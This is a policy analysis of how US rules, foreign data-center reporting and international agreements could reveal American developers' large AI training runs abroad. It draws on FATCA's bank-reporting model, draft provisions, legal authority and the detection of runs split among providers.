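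Many countries' laws barred banks from sending customer data to a foreign government. The United States negotiated agreements that remove those obstacles, as the IRS's *FATCA information for governments* explains. Under a Model 1 agreement, banks report to their own tax authority, which passes the data to the IRS. Under Model 2, they report to the IRS directly. The U.S. Treasury's *Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act* lists 113 jurisdictions, though a few, including China, have only agreed in substance. Norway, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates all have Model 1 agreements in force.

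When an unmarried Californian has $80,000 in an Oslo bank, the bank establishes that the customer is American and asks for their Social Security number. After the year ends, it sends the customer's name, address, number, balance and income to the Norwegian tax authority, which forwards them to the IRS. The Californian lists the same account on Form 8938, which FATCA added to the tax return for people with more than $50,000 in foreign assets (the threshold is higher for some filers). The IRS can then compare the two reports. The Californian also has to file an FBAR, because FATCA didn't replace it.

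### What the reports achieved

FATCA got foreign banks to report. Johannesen and colleagues counted about 45,000 institutions in 190 countries that reported 4.6 million accounts holding about $4 trillion for 2018. ITEP's *Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA)*, from a tax policy think tank, credits the law's strong enforcement mechanism. Some institutions still did not participate, and American payers withheld more than $4 billion from them between 2014 and 2022, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Has Not Successfully Addressed the Highest Balance Foreign Account Tax* (2026), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for taxes.

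The IRS often couldn't match a reported account to a tax return, because nearly half of the 8.8 million records it had received by September 2017 lacked a valid taxpayer number. Almost all the accounts without a number in 2018 came from Model 1 countries. Most countries use that model, and the IRS had given banks there until 2020 to supply missing numbers for older accounts.

Better data might not have changed much, judging by how the IRS handled its best leads. TIGTA reviewed 405 people with very large foreign balances who appeared not to have filed Form 8938 for 2019 to 2021. The IRS examined 12 of them and assessed $39.7 million in additional tax on five. It sent letters to 241 others, and 34 of those amended their returns, reporting about $1.4 million in additional tax. None of the 241 had to pay the initial $10,000 penalty for not filing.

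Some of those leads may have been errors. Three outliers accounted for nearly $6 trillion of the reported balances, more than the 2018 total for all Americans' foreign accounts. The IRS could still have written to the account holders and required an explanation, but it didn't do so for most of them.

The IRS had spent almost $683 million on FATCA by the end of fiscal year 2024. Congress's tax economists had projected that the law would raise $8 billion from 2010 to 2020, but nobody knows how much it has raised. The inspector general recommended better measures of the law's effect, and the IRS refused, saying it treats FATCA like any other third-party reporting.

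Most of the benefit could have come from people who started declaring their income without contact from the IRS. Johannesen and colleagues considered several scenarios, starting from the $1.9 trillion that Americans held in tax havens. The table shows the low and high ends of two of their ranges.

| Step | Cautious assumptions | Optimistic assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly return on $1.9 trillion | 5%, or $95 billion | 7%, or $133 billion |
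| Tax due on that income | 15%, or $14.3 billion | 25%, or $33.3 billion |
| Extra share of income declared because of FATCA | 5 percentage points | 35 percentage points |
| Extra tax per year | About $0.7 billion | About $11.6 billion |

They took no position on which figures were right. Most of the difference comes from the third row, the effect that the IRS doesn't measure. Other studies they cite found that some Americans brought money home after FATCA, and that some owners of offshore wealth elsewhere appeared to move it into real estate and art, which the reporting systems don't cover.

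### Banks that turned Americans away

Some banks stopped serving Americans. Americans abroad told GAO that banks had closed their accounts or refused to open new ones. Smaller institutions were more likely to do this, because a customer with only a payroll account didn't bring in enough money to justify the cost and the risk of a mistake. Customers with large balances had less trouble. One person said banks in his country would accept an American with more than $500,000.

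The number of Americans who gave up their citizenship rose from 1,601 in 2011 to 4,449 in 2016, and GAO attributed the increase partly to these difficulties. GAO interviewed only a small group in five countries, so its interviews show that banks refused Americans but not how often.

Form 8938 and the FBAR ask for much of the same information, and about three quarters of the people who filed Form 8938 for 2015 and 2016 also filed an FBAR. An accounting firm in Japan typically charged $300 to $800 for Form 8938 and $150 to $500 for the FBAR. Reporting on cluster leases would involve the same duplication if several agencies designed their own forms.

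### From bank accounts to cluster leases

Each part of the banking system has a rough equivalent for the California developer that rents a cluster in Norway.

| Banking | Computing |
|---|---|
| An American's account at a Norwegian bank | An American developer's lease of a Norwegian cluster |
| The owner files an FBAR | The developer reports the lease to Commerce |
| The bank reports the account under FATCA | The Norwegian company reports the lease |
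| American payers withhold 30 percent from a bank that won't report | Commerce denies chip licenses to a company that won't report |
| The IRS compares the reports | Commerce compares the reports |
| An agreement with Norway lets the bank share customer data | An agreement with Norway lets the company share customer data |

Having both reports would remove the need to rely on the developer's word. The UBS case suggests that the developer would also report more carefully if it knew the company was filing a report too.

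An American who owns more than half of a foreign company generally has to report that company's accounts on the FBAR. Applying the same rule to leases would address the subsidiary problem by requiring a California developer to report a cluster that its Irish subsidiary rented.

Copying FATCA's definitions would be a mistake. Its bank reports leave out publicly traded American corporations, which makes some sense in a law about people hiding income. In a rule about computing, the same exemption would leave out Microsoft and Google. The yearly schedule is also too slow. The first FATCA reports were due on March 31 of the following year, so on that schedule Commerce would not learn about a training run that ended on October 30 until five months later.

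### Where the comparison fails

FATCA covers millions of accounts, while Commerce expected no more than 15 companies to exceed its reporting thresholds in 2024. If one of them lacked an identification number, an official could resolve the problem with a phone call. Norwegian data centers would also have less reason than banks to turn Americans away, since a developer that rents 50,000 chips is more like the bank customer with $500,000 than the one with a payroll account. A low threshold could still hurt small American start-ups, because foreign providers might decide they weren't worth the paperwork.

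A bank report can lead to a tax bill, but training a model in Norway is legal and creates no debt to Commerce. Officials would need some other use for a lease report, such as asking how the developer protects the model's weights. The IRS neglected many of its largest cases even though it could have collected money from them. With no money to collect, Commerce would have less incentive to follow up, although it would also have far fewer reports to read.

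A lease report could also reveal a developer's plan to train a new model. Unlike Model 2, Model 1 would send the report through the Norwegian government, where another set of officials would learn of the plan and another computer system would store it.

The biggest difference is how much pressure the United States can apply. FATCA's withholding is a tax that Congress enacted, and after the Supreme Court's tariff ruling a president couldn't impose a similar one under the emergency law. The ruling doesn't affect chip licenses, but a Norwegian company doesn't currently need one to serve American developers, so Commerce would first have to require it. Withholding also affects every covered payment a bank receives, while a chip license matters only when a data center operator wants more chips.

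A provider could also avoid such a rule by buying chips that US export rules don't cover, much as a bank could stop investing in the United States. For now it would lose American customers by doing so, but if Chinese chips matched US ones, a Norwegian company could serve American developers without depending on the Commerce Department.

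## Which changes to US rules would close the gap?

Two changes together would close most of the gap. Congress could require developers to report any large training run, wherever it takes place, and to include a signed statement from each provider. Commerce could also require foreign data centers to agree to report such runs as a condition of receiving more American chips. If the California developer in the example did not report its run in Norway, Commerce could still learn of it from the Norwegian company.

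Neither change is close to taking effect. Commerce could make smaller changes sooner, but they would either leave the developer an easy way around the rule or depend on laws that may not support them.

### From identity checks to a second report

The idea of using cloud providers to watch AI development is older than the January 2024 proposal. Egan and Heim wanted providers to investigate any customer that used about as much computing as training GPT-4 took. The provider would find out who owned and ran the customer and what the computing was for, then tell the government about customers that matched a "high-risk" profile. One suggested warning sign was a request for much more computing than leading models used, which could apply to an American developer as easily as a foreign one.

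In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) wanted providers to keep records on American developers too, so that the government could check the developers' own reports. They also wanted the rules to cover companies that train on their own machines, so that a developer couldn't avoid the rules by claiming not to be a cloud customer. They expected this to require new legislation.

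Some later proposals go further. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, proposes that providers refuse large amounts of computing to customers they haven't verified, and that regulators inspect usage logs. These rules would let governments stop a training run, but governments need much less authority just to find out about a run in Norway.

The 2023 and 2024 proposals both relied on agreements with other governments to reach foreign providers, with limits on chip exports as backing if necessary. They left open what US rules could do about an American developer until those agreements were in place.

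### Five draft provisions

Neither Commerce nor Congress wrote any of the wording in these drafts. In each draft, a US person controls a company if that person holds more than half of its votes, which is the main test in Treasury's outbound investment rules.

The smallest change is a subsidiary amendment to the January 2024 proposal:

> "US cloud provider" includes any foreign company that a US person controls. A provider must report every large training run on machines outside the United States, whatever the customer's nationality.

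Without the second sentence, an American cloud company's Irish subsidiary would only confirm that the developer was American. Even with both sentences, the amendment doesn't cover the Norwegian company, so the developer could avoid the report by changing suppliers.

A lease report would put the duty on the customer:

> A US person must notify Commerce within 15 days if it and the companies it controls have leased enough computing power abroad to perform more than 10²⁶ operations in any 90 days. They must add up all their leases and assume the chips run at maximum speed.

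About 5,100 of the chips in the earlier example, running for 90 days, would reach this threshold. Counting at maximum speed means Commerce doesn't have to know how efficiently a developer uses the chips. But it also covers leases unrelated to training, such as a large cluster that answers users' questions. A developer could still avoid the report by renting fewer chips for longer. At 40 percent efficiency, a run of 10²⁶ operations would not have to be reported if it lasted more than 225 days.

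A developer report would revive the September 2024 proposal and settle the doubts about training abroad:

> A US person must report any training run above 10²⁶ operations that it conducts, directs or pays for, wherever the machines are and whoever owns them. All the training of one model counts as a single run.

The September 2024 proposal already seemed to cover the run in Norway. The new wording would matter more for a developer that hired the Norwegian company to do the training, or one that called each stage of training a separate run. An Irish subsidiary that planned and paid for its own run would still not be covered.

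A chip-license condition would make the data center report:

> Anyone sending advanced AI chips to a data center abroad needs a license, unless the operator has agreed to report every training run above 10²⁶ operations. The report must name the customer and its ultimate parent, whatever their nationality.

The November 2026 remote-access rule already requires operators to find out where a customer's parent company is headquartered, so they should have the parent's name on file. The license requirement would be harder to introduce, because Commerce would have to create one for countries such as Norway before it could offer operators a way to avoid it.

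The last draft is a training-run notice, which Congress would have to enact:

> A developer must notify Commerce before it or a company it controls starts a training run that it expects to exceed 10²⁶ operations, wherever the machines are. The notice must include a signed statement from each outside provider listing the chips it will supply and when.

If Congress defined "developer" as broadly as the FRONTIER Act does, the notice would cover any company that trains such a model and does business in the United States. The signed statement would also work outside US jurisdiction, because the Norwegian company would probably sign one page to win a $144 million contract.

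But the provider signs only if the developer asks. A developer that ignored the law wouldn't ask, and the Norwegian company would have no duty to tell anyone about the run.

### Five cases compared

The table shows whether Commerce would receive a report under each draft if everyone obeyed it. Each case involves the earlier run of 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations. The customer is the California developer and the chips are American unless otherwise noted.

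| | Subsidiary amendment | Lease report | Developer report | Chip-license condition | Training-run notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Norwegian provider | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it needs new chips | Yes |
| American cloud's Irish subsidiary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it needs new chips | Yes |
| Developer's Irish subsidiary rents from the Norwegian provider | No | Yes | Only if the parent directs or pays for the run | Yes, if the provider needs new chips | Yes |
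| Norwegian provider with non-US chips | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Run split among five independent foreign providers | No | Yes | Yes | No, unless the threshold is lower | Yes |
| Legal authority | Emergency powers, probably with a new emergency | Emergency powers, probably with a new emergency | Defense Production Act, if Congress renews it | Export Control Reform Act | A new law |
| Likely challengers | American cloud companies | Developers | Developers | Chipmakers, data centers and developers, on narrow grounds | Developers and providers, on constitutional grounds |

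The lease report and the training-run notice cover all five cases, but both rely on the developer to report. The chip-license condition covers fewer, but it is the only draft that would require an independent foreign company to report without the developer's help. It would also cover a French developer in Norway.

### What the challengers could argue

The subsidiary amendment and the lease report would probably depend on a new emergency declaration over foreign theft of American AI models. A developer could reply that its training run is not a foreign threat. Unless a new order expressly included their subsidiaries, American cloud companies could repeat the objection that persuaded Commerce to leave them out in 2021.

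The Defense Production Act, if Congress renews it, fits the developer report better. But Heim and colleagues doubted that it could support more than industry surveys. A permanent system for collecting and checking reports would be easier to challenge than an occasional survey.

Commerce would be safest from lawsuits if it issued the rule under export control law. *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong 2026) examines a different dispute, over the government's demand for a share of Nvidia's revenue from China, but the same limits on lawsuits would apply here. Congress has barred the usual legal challenge to agency decisions under that law, so a company has to show that Commerce violated the Constitution or a clear, specific prohibition in the statute. In two earlier cases against Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, the plaintiffs couldn't identify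 such a prohibition.

Nvidia could probably show that the chip-license condition reduced its sales, and an American developer could point to higher prices. Those harms might give them standing to sue, but they would still have to show that Commerce had violated a prohibition. The prohibition Dong relies on bars fees for license applications, so Commerce couldn't fund the reporting system by charging operators for a license.

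The strength of a constitutional challenge to a reporting rule would depend on what providers had to report. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, concludes that the government could probably require cloud companies to report how much computing a customer used and when. Under the First Amendment, courts allow the government to require disclosure of factual, uncontroversial business information if the burden is reasonable. Customers would also have trouble claiming Fourth Amendment privacy for usage records that the provider keeps for its own business.

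Asking a provider to judge whether a model could help hackers would be riskier, because that judgment is an opinion. Forcing the provider to break a customer's encryption to find out would be riskier still. A threshold based on the number of operations wouldn't require that judgment, unlike the January 2024 proposal's definition of a reportable model.

Under the chip-license draft, operators would still have to recognize training, which they can't always do. Researchers have built software that uses data from the machines to tell types of AI work apart. Heim and colleagues cite a test in which it was right 95 percent of the time across ten model designs, but they warn that even a 5 percent error rate could be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer. Operators could avoid the problem by reporting every customer who uses more than a certain amount of computing and leaving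 Commerce to ask what it was for.

### Splitting a run among providers

Bank customers used to split cash transactions above $10,000 into smaller ones to avoid reports. Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime. A developer could avoid reports on a training run in the same way, by splitting it into smaller parts.

Suppose the California developer rents its 50,000 chips from five companies in different countries and uses them together for 60 days. The chips run at the same speed and efficiency as before, and no single provider sells the developer 10²⁶ operations.

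| Provider's location | Chips | Operations in 60 days | Day the rental passes 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 18,000 | 9.3 × 10²⁵ | 7 |
| Finland | 14,000 | 7.3 × 10²⁵ | 9 |
| Sweden | 10,000 | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 12 |
| Britain | 6,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 20 |
| Portugal | 2,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 58 |
| Total | 50,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | |

Under the lease report, the developer report or the training-run notice, the developer would have to count the whole run, so splitting it among providers wouldn't change the developer's duty. But with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the split would leave the providers with nothing to report to Commerce.

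Suppose the chip-license condition made operators report at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the original threshold. By day 12, Commerce would have reports from Norway, Finland and Sweden, each showing only 10²⁵ operations, for a total of 3 × 10²⁵. But if the reports also gave the number of chips, Commerce could see that the developer was using 42,000 of them, with a combined speed of 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. At that rate they would reach 10²⁶ on day 28. Commerce would have time to call the developer, even though the British and Portuguese chips would bring the run to the threshold earlier, on day 24.

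Heim and colleagues recommended measuring both speed and total computing for this reason. Egan and Heim had suggested that providers set internal warnings at 50 and 80 percent of a threshold. Those levels would be too high for this purpose. If operators reported at 50 percent, Commerce would receive the second report on day 42, more than two weeks after the run had passed 10²⁶ operations.

Commerce could add up the reports only if it knew the customers were connected. The developer might sign the Norwegian lease itself, use its Irish subsidiary in Sweden and set up a new company for Britain. The draft therefore requires the name of the ultimate parent. A developer could still evade this requirement by using a shell company with false owners.

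A large total also doesn't prove that there was one large run. Egan and Heim estimated that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing as the training run, because developers do many experiments first. If the five rentals included all of that work, the final run might have used between 0.65 × 10²⁶ and 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, a range that spans the threshold. Commerce would have to ask how the computing was used. It could check the answer against the providers' records of data entering and leaving each site, since machines training the same model have to exchange results.

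Heim and colleagues thought it would be difficult for a developer to stay below the reporting threshold by splitting a training run among providers, because it would need more than ten of them. They assumed that the next generation of models would take about ten times as much computing as the threshold. The run in this example is only 2.6 times the threshold, so three providers would be enough. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations would raise the number to 26.

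Finding that many providers is harder but may now be possible. Copenhagen Economics (2026), a consultancy, cites evidence of more than 100 providers of computing for generative AI and says buyers often use several. Many of these providers may be too small or too busy to help, but large sites are becoming more common. Sieker (2025) describes an EU plan for 19 "AI Factories," each with the computing power of up to 25,000 H100 chips. A developer using all of one such site for 60 days would perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the original threshold. The EU intends these sites for researchers and smaller companies, so a leading American developer probably couldn't rent one, but they show how much computing a single site can provide while staying below the limit.

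Splitting a training run across data centers used to be harder, because connections between data centers are much slower than those inside them. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that newer training methods need less communication, which makes using several clusters more practical. They expect this to increase the risk of structuring and make large runs harder to detect. Egan also worked on the 2023 and 2024 proposals, so the paper partly updates them.

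Seferis and Fist are more optimistic in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, where they develop a detection method based on what cloud providers can realistically observe. But Commerce can't use those observations unless it receives them, and each provider sees only its own share of a run. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* recommends monitoring customers below the main threshold for signs of structuring.

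Providers could also compare customer lists, as Egan and Heim suggested. Cryptographic methods can show two companies which customers they share without revealing the rest. But competitors that exchange customer information risk breaking antitrust law. Having each provider report to Commerce avoids that risk, because the government does the comparison.

The lower threshold would trigger reports on many customers who have no plans to train a leading model, because renting about 1,900 chips for 60 days would be enough. Commerce could limit the reporting burden by asking only for the customer, its parent, the number of chips and the rental dates.

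### Lost customers, privacy law and leaks

Like critics of the January 2024 proposal, Heim and colleagues worried that customers would move to countries with fewer rules. That risk depends on who has to report. The subsidiary amendment would increase it, because a developer could avoid the rule by switching from an American cloud company to an independent Norwegian one. The training-run notice would give developers no such reason to move, because they would have to file the same notice whether they trained in Norway, Ireland or Virginia.

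The lease report applies only to computing abroad, so a developer could avoid it by training in Texas, and Norway could reasonably complain that it discriminates against Norwegian data centers. Requiring an equivalent report for training in the United States would address that complaint, but the emergency law probably doesn't authorize such a requirement.

American chipmakers have the most to lose from the chip-license condition, since they could lose sales if foreign companies switched to chips that US rules don't cover. But for now, those chips are slower, and switching to them should cost a Norwegian company much more than filing one short report per large customer. Foreign governments may object more strongly to the license requirement itself than to the reports. Morrison Foerster noted that Commerce decided to abandon the AI Diffusion Rule after protests from industry and allies, so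 Commerce would now have to change its position.

Foreign privacy law would be a smaller obstacle than it first appears. Heim and colleagues pointed out that Europe's top court has struck down two agreements for transferring data between the EU and the United States, but those agreements covered personal data. A report that a California company rented 50,000 chips for 60 days contains almost none, especially if it leaves out employees' names. The provider could also put the reporting duty in the rental contract, so the customer agrees to it in advance. With the training-run notice, the developer itself would send the information, and the provider would only give a statement to its customer.

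The risk that developers' training plans will leak is harder to dismiss. Heim and colleagues suggested that providers report only when they had good reason to suspect a violation, which would keep most customers' plans out of government files. The Norwegian company would find this hard to do because it can't tell whether the developer has already notified Commerce.

Commerce could solve this by sending the developer a receipt for its notice, which the Norwegian company would ask to see before turning on the chips. If the developer had no receipt, the company would report the rental. Commerce would then have one report on each honest developer, and would get a report from the company only when something was wrong. To catch structuring, the company would have to ask for either a receipt or a signed statement that the chips weren't part of a larger run, even for rentals well below 10²⁶ operations.

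### The case for doing nothing

American developers that train abroad already have duties to California and, if they sell in Europe, to the EU. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. An auditor might come across the Norwegian contract.

Commerce doesn't currently receive regular reports on large training runs inside the United States either, so a developer doesn't avoid such a report by training in Norway. A rule for training abroad would therefore make sense only as part of a rule that covers training anywhere, which is another argument for the training-run notice over the lease report.

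Existing laws may be enough if officials only want to examine models around the time of release. Commerce can't use them to ask about security during training, because the only early notice goes to EU regulators. But if Commerce has no plan for using a notice of its own, it would be better not to collect such sensitive information.

The state laws may also change. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. The mood in Congress has since shifted. Hashim and colleagues describe three serious frontier AI bills in early December: a draft of the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. None would override stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have.

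All three bills would create a regulator within Commerce to oversee evaluations of advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company released a model, but that step comes too late to reveal a training run in progress. A different House bill, described in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), would make developers report dangerous capabilities, which they can do only once there is a model to test.

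Any of these bills could include the training-run notice, and the new regulator would be an obvious recipient. But passing one will be difficult. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. This Congress is nearly over, so the notice would probably have to wait for the next one.

### What the best combination would miss

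The training-run notice and the chip-license condition would work best together because each makes up for a weakness in the other. The notice covers providers with non-US chips and counts the parts of a split run together. The license condition gives Commerce another source of information if the developer doesn't report a run. If Congress didn't act, the president could use the lease report in place of the notice. The lease report and the license condition would cover the same five cases, but a court would be more likely to strike down the lease report than the notice.

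Commerce could still miss a developer that broke the law and rented non-US chips, since the Norwegian company would have no reason to report it. A data center that had bought all its American chips before the license condition began and didn't need more would also have no reason to report such a developer.

A developer that owned its foreign data center would be both customer and operator, so no independent company could contradict its reports. Heim and colleagues saw a similar danger when a developer and its cloud provider are close business partners, because both profit from the model and might agree on a false report. They recommended extra outside scrutiny and whistleblower protections. US inspectors could visit a data center in the United States, but they would need the Norwegian government's permission to visit one in Norway.

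## What could host countries agree to do?

Norway could require data centers on its territory to report large rentals, then pass each report to the home government of the developer renting the computers. In return, the United States could report Norwegian developers that rent in Virginia. The security terms governments have published so far are mostly meant to keep Chinese companies away from American chips. None clearly requires anyone to report an American developer's training run.

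### What a host can do that Washington can't

A data center depends on the country where it is built for land, electricity and permits. Norway can order the Norwegian company to keep customer records, send inspectors to read them and fine the company if it refuses. The US Commerce Department can't do any of this without Norway's help.

Indonesia used these powers in 2026, when the FBI was trying to trace Nvidia chips that Megaspeed had bought. At the FBI's request, Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary, according to *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026). They found unused server racks with the AI chips missing, which suggests that the chips were never installed there.

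A host country also needs a law that covers the activity. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 12 that he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. He couldn't see which law would apply if the company had bought the chips for its own data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Malaysia was investigating the company within a week, but there would be more reason for such doubt in the Norwegian case, because an American developer's training run in Norway is legal. Norwegian officials would probably need a new law before they could demand regular reports about such runs.

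### Three ways to share the information

Norway could pass its own know-your-customer law, which would make data centers identify large customers and keep records that the US could request. If Commerce had questions about the California developer, it would ask a Norwegian authority, which would get the data center's records and send them on. Very little information would leave Norway, and most developers' plans would stay private. But Commerce could ask only if it already suspected something, which is why the IRS rarely used similar requests for bank records before FATCA. So this arrangement would be more useful for checking a developer's story than for discovering a training run.

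**Automatic notice.** The Norwegian company could instead notify the Norwegian authority whenever a rental passed a threshold, and the authority would forward the notice to the customer's home government. Commerce would then learn about training runs it didn't already know about. But Norwegian officials would regularly handle American companies' secrets, even when nobody suspected wrongdoing.

The United States could promise a country access to advanced chips if the country wrote customer checks and reporting into its data centers' operating permits. Operators could report to their own government, to Commerce or to both. Part of this idea comes from a US program that took effect in October 2024. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that, to receive chips without separate licenses, data center operators might have to give Commerce detailed information about their customers, and the host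 country had to promise that the technology would be safe.

A permit would remain useful even after an operator had bought all the chips it needed, because the operator couldn't stay open without one. But Norwegian companies can already buy American chips without a license, so Washington has less to offer Norway than it had for the United Arab Emirates.

### What the Gulf agreements require

In May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a partnership, along with the planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The US Department of Commerce said the two countries would work together on know-your-customer protocols for the campus's computing power, which is "reserved for US hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) "and approved cloud service providers". In another announcement, the department promised a working group within 30 days to carry out the agreement and monitor its progress.

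A month after the announcement, US officials still hadn't settled the security conditions for exporting the chips, according to The New Arab's *US-UAE multi-billion dollar AI data campus deal not finalised*. The Commerce Department approved the first large sales in November 2025. They consisted of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors for G42 and the Saudi company Humain, enough for a 100-megawatt data center in each country, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*.

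G42's approval came with security and reporting requirements. Commerce might learn that an American developer had rented a cluster in Abu Dhabi if G42 must list all its large customers, but not if it must list only customers with ties to China. Export licenses are generally confidential, so outsiders can't tell which requirement applies. Outsiders also can't tell from the approval of Humain's chips whether Humain has to screen customers or what it has to report about them.

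G42 also runs what the two governments call the Regulated Technology Environment. *Ambassador Al Otaiba Celebrates UAE-US AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), published by UAE Perspectives, a site that promotes the UAE's views, describes it as a set of physical and cybersecurity protocols. These would help protect a model's weights from theft, but they aren't a way of reporting who is training the model.

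At a working group meeting in March 2026, the United States reaffirmed the UAE's access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance". According to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), G42 and its American partners were also exploring a "common operating picture", a shared display that gives several organizations the same live information. If the display showed who was using how many chips, it could reveal a large training run sooner than any written report. But it might show only security alarms.

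In July 2026 Commerce gave up some of its influence over chip sales to the UAE. Most companies there still need a license for advanced chips, but *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) exempts Emirati government agencies, G42 and the cloud company Core42. It also exempts eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The rule doesn't require any of them to screen customers or report training runs in exchange, and Commerce can't add those conditions to a license if the sale doesn't need one.

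The exemption doesn't override export rules about how chips are used. Under the November 2026 remote-access rule, G42 would still need a license to provide a large amount of computing to Chinese companies. This is the clearest of the duties that are public, but it wouldn't apply if the customer were American.

Commerce could make reports on all large customers a condition of renewing the exemptions for G42 and Core42. The exemptions expire on April 6, 2027, unless Commerce decides otherwise, and the rule requires both companies to apply again if they haven't become US companies by then. If G42 became a US company and Commerce revived the January 2024 proposal, the proposal would cover G42, but G42 would still have nothing to report about the California developer.

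### Singapore and Malaysia respond to the November rule

Singapore did not object openly to the November rule. Two ministries said they were studying it and talking to US officials about "trusted access for Singapore companies" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). They also said Singapore doesn't condone companies using their ties to the country to get around other countries' laws.

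Singapore has a reason to want such access, because the new license requirement puts its data center companies at a disadvantage to American ones operating there. A deal could give Singaporean companies easier access in return for stricter customer checks. Checks that covered only Chinese ownership would not reveal the California developer's training run.

Malaysia has been more specific. It will tell all 117 approved data center projects to comply with the US rules once the requirements are communicated, and it is asking Washington how the rules apply to services for third parties (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). On November 24, after Commerce had blacklisted seven companies, including Megaspeed and Speedmatrix, Malaysia's investment agency prepared to advise data centers not to host or serve them (Tan, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert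 over US-blacklisted firms*, 2026). A host can act quickly when Washington names companies, but an American developer wouldn't be on such a list.

Johari is also considering a law to monitor data centers. Companies planning to build one would have to disclose who will operate it, where it will be and how many AI chips it will contain. Malaysia would then know about a 50,000-chip cluster, but not necessarily who had rented it. Requiring disclosure of large customers too would bring the law much closer to what Commerce would need.

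Thailand's vice minister for commerce told CNBC that officials would examine data centers more closely because Thailand didn't want to become a hub for sending American chips to China, Ang reported. The EU agreed in an August 2025 trade statement to work toward security requirements like those of the United States, to keep technology from reaching countries of concern. That commitment wouldn't by itself require data centers to report American customers, and it doesn't cover Norway, which isn't an EU member.

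| Arrangement | Whom it screens for | Would Commerce learn about the California developer's run? | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–UAE partnership | Customers without approved access | Possibly, through G42's reports | What G42 has to report |
| July 2026 exemption for the UAE | Chinese users, through other export rules | No | The rule itself is public |
| Chip approval for Saudi Arabia's Humain | Unclear | Unclear | The license terms |
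| Singapore's talks with Washington | Probably Chinese users | Unclear | The terms under discussion |
| Malaysia's advice to data centers | Seven blacklisted companies | No | Nothing that would affect the result |
| Malaysia's possible monitoring law | Operators and their chips | No, unless it also covers customers | The wording of any bill |

### A clause for Norway

An agreement that revealed the offshore run could be short. Neither government has proposed this wording:

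> A data center operator must notify its government within five working days of leasing a customer enough computing power to perform more than 10²⁶ operations in any 90 days, if the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered in the other country. The notice must name the customer, its ultimate parent and the data center, and give the number and type of chips and the lease dates. The operator must report the chip-hours used within five working days of the end of the lease. Each government must forward these notices to the other within five working days, keep them confidential and use them only to oversee AI training.

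As in the draft lease report, the count assumes the chips run at maximum speed, so the operator could apply the test by reading its own contract. The clause would also cover a lease signed by the developer's Irish subsidiary, because its ultimate parent is in California.

Suppose the developer signs its lease for 50,000 chips on June 15, 2026, and trains from September 1 to October 30. At maximum speed, the chips could perform about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations in those 60 days, more than six times the threshold.

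| Deadline | Who sends the notice | Who receives it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 22 | Norwegian company | Norwegian authority | The developer's name, 50,000 chips, September 1 to October 30 |
| June 29 | Norwegian authority | Commerce | The same information |
| November 6 | Norwegian company | Norwegian authority | 72 million chip-hours used |
| November 13 | Norwegian authority | Commerce | The same information |

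Commerce would know about the lease nine weeks before training began and could ask the developer how it planned to protect the model. After the run, it could compare the chip-hours with the developer's own account. The clause wouldn't require the developer to answer, so Commerce would need its survey power under the Defense Production Act or a new law to compel an answer.

The notice would also arrive in time to be useful if the developer moved quickly. If the developer signed a lease on July 20 and started training on August 1, Norway would notify Commerce by August 3. Under the September 2024 proposal, the developer's first notice wouldn't have been due until October 15.

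A developer that owned its Norwegian data center would have no lease to report. The two governments could solve this by treating a company's use of its own machines as a lease. Norway could then inspect the site if it doubted the company's figures.

### What Norway might want in return

The notices would give Norway some useful information. A data center where someone is training a leading AI model is an obvious target for foreign spies, and Norwegian security officials would want to know about it. But the United States would benefit most, so Norway would probably ask for something in return.

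Norway would probably ask in return for the same reports on Norwegian developers that use American clouds. The US would have trouble agreeing because the January 2024 proposal is dormant, and it would need a new rule or law before it could carry out its half of the clause. Critics could also raise the Stored Communications Act again.

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its own investigations despite repeated requests, especially over Super Micro, an American server supplier. A government with that experience may be reluctant to promise Washington automatic reports without getting any in return.

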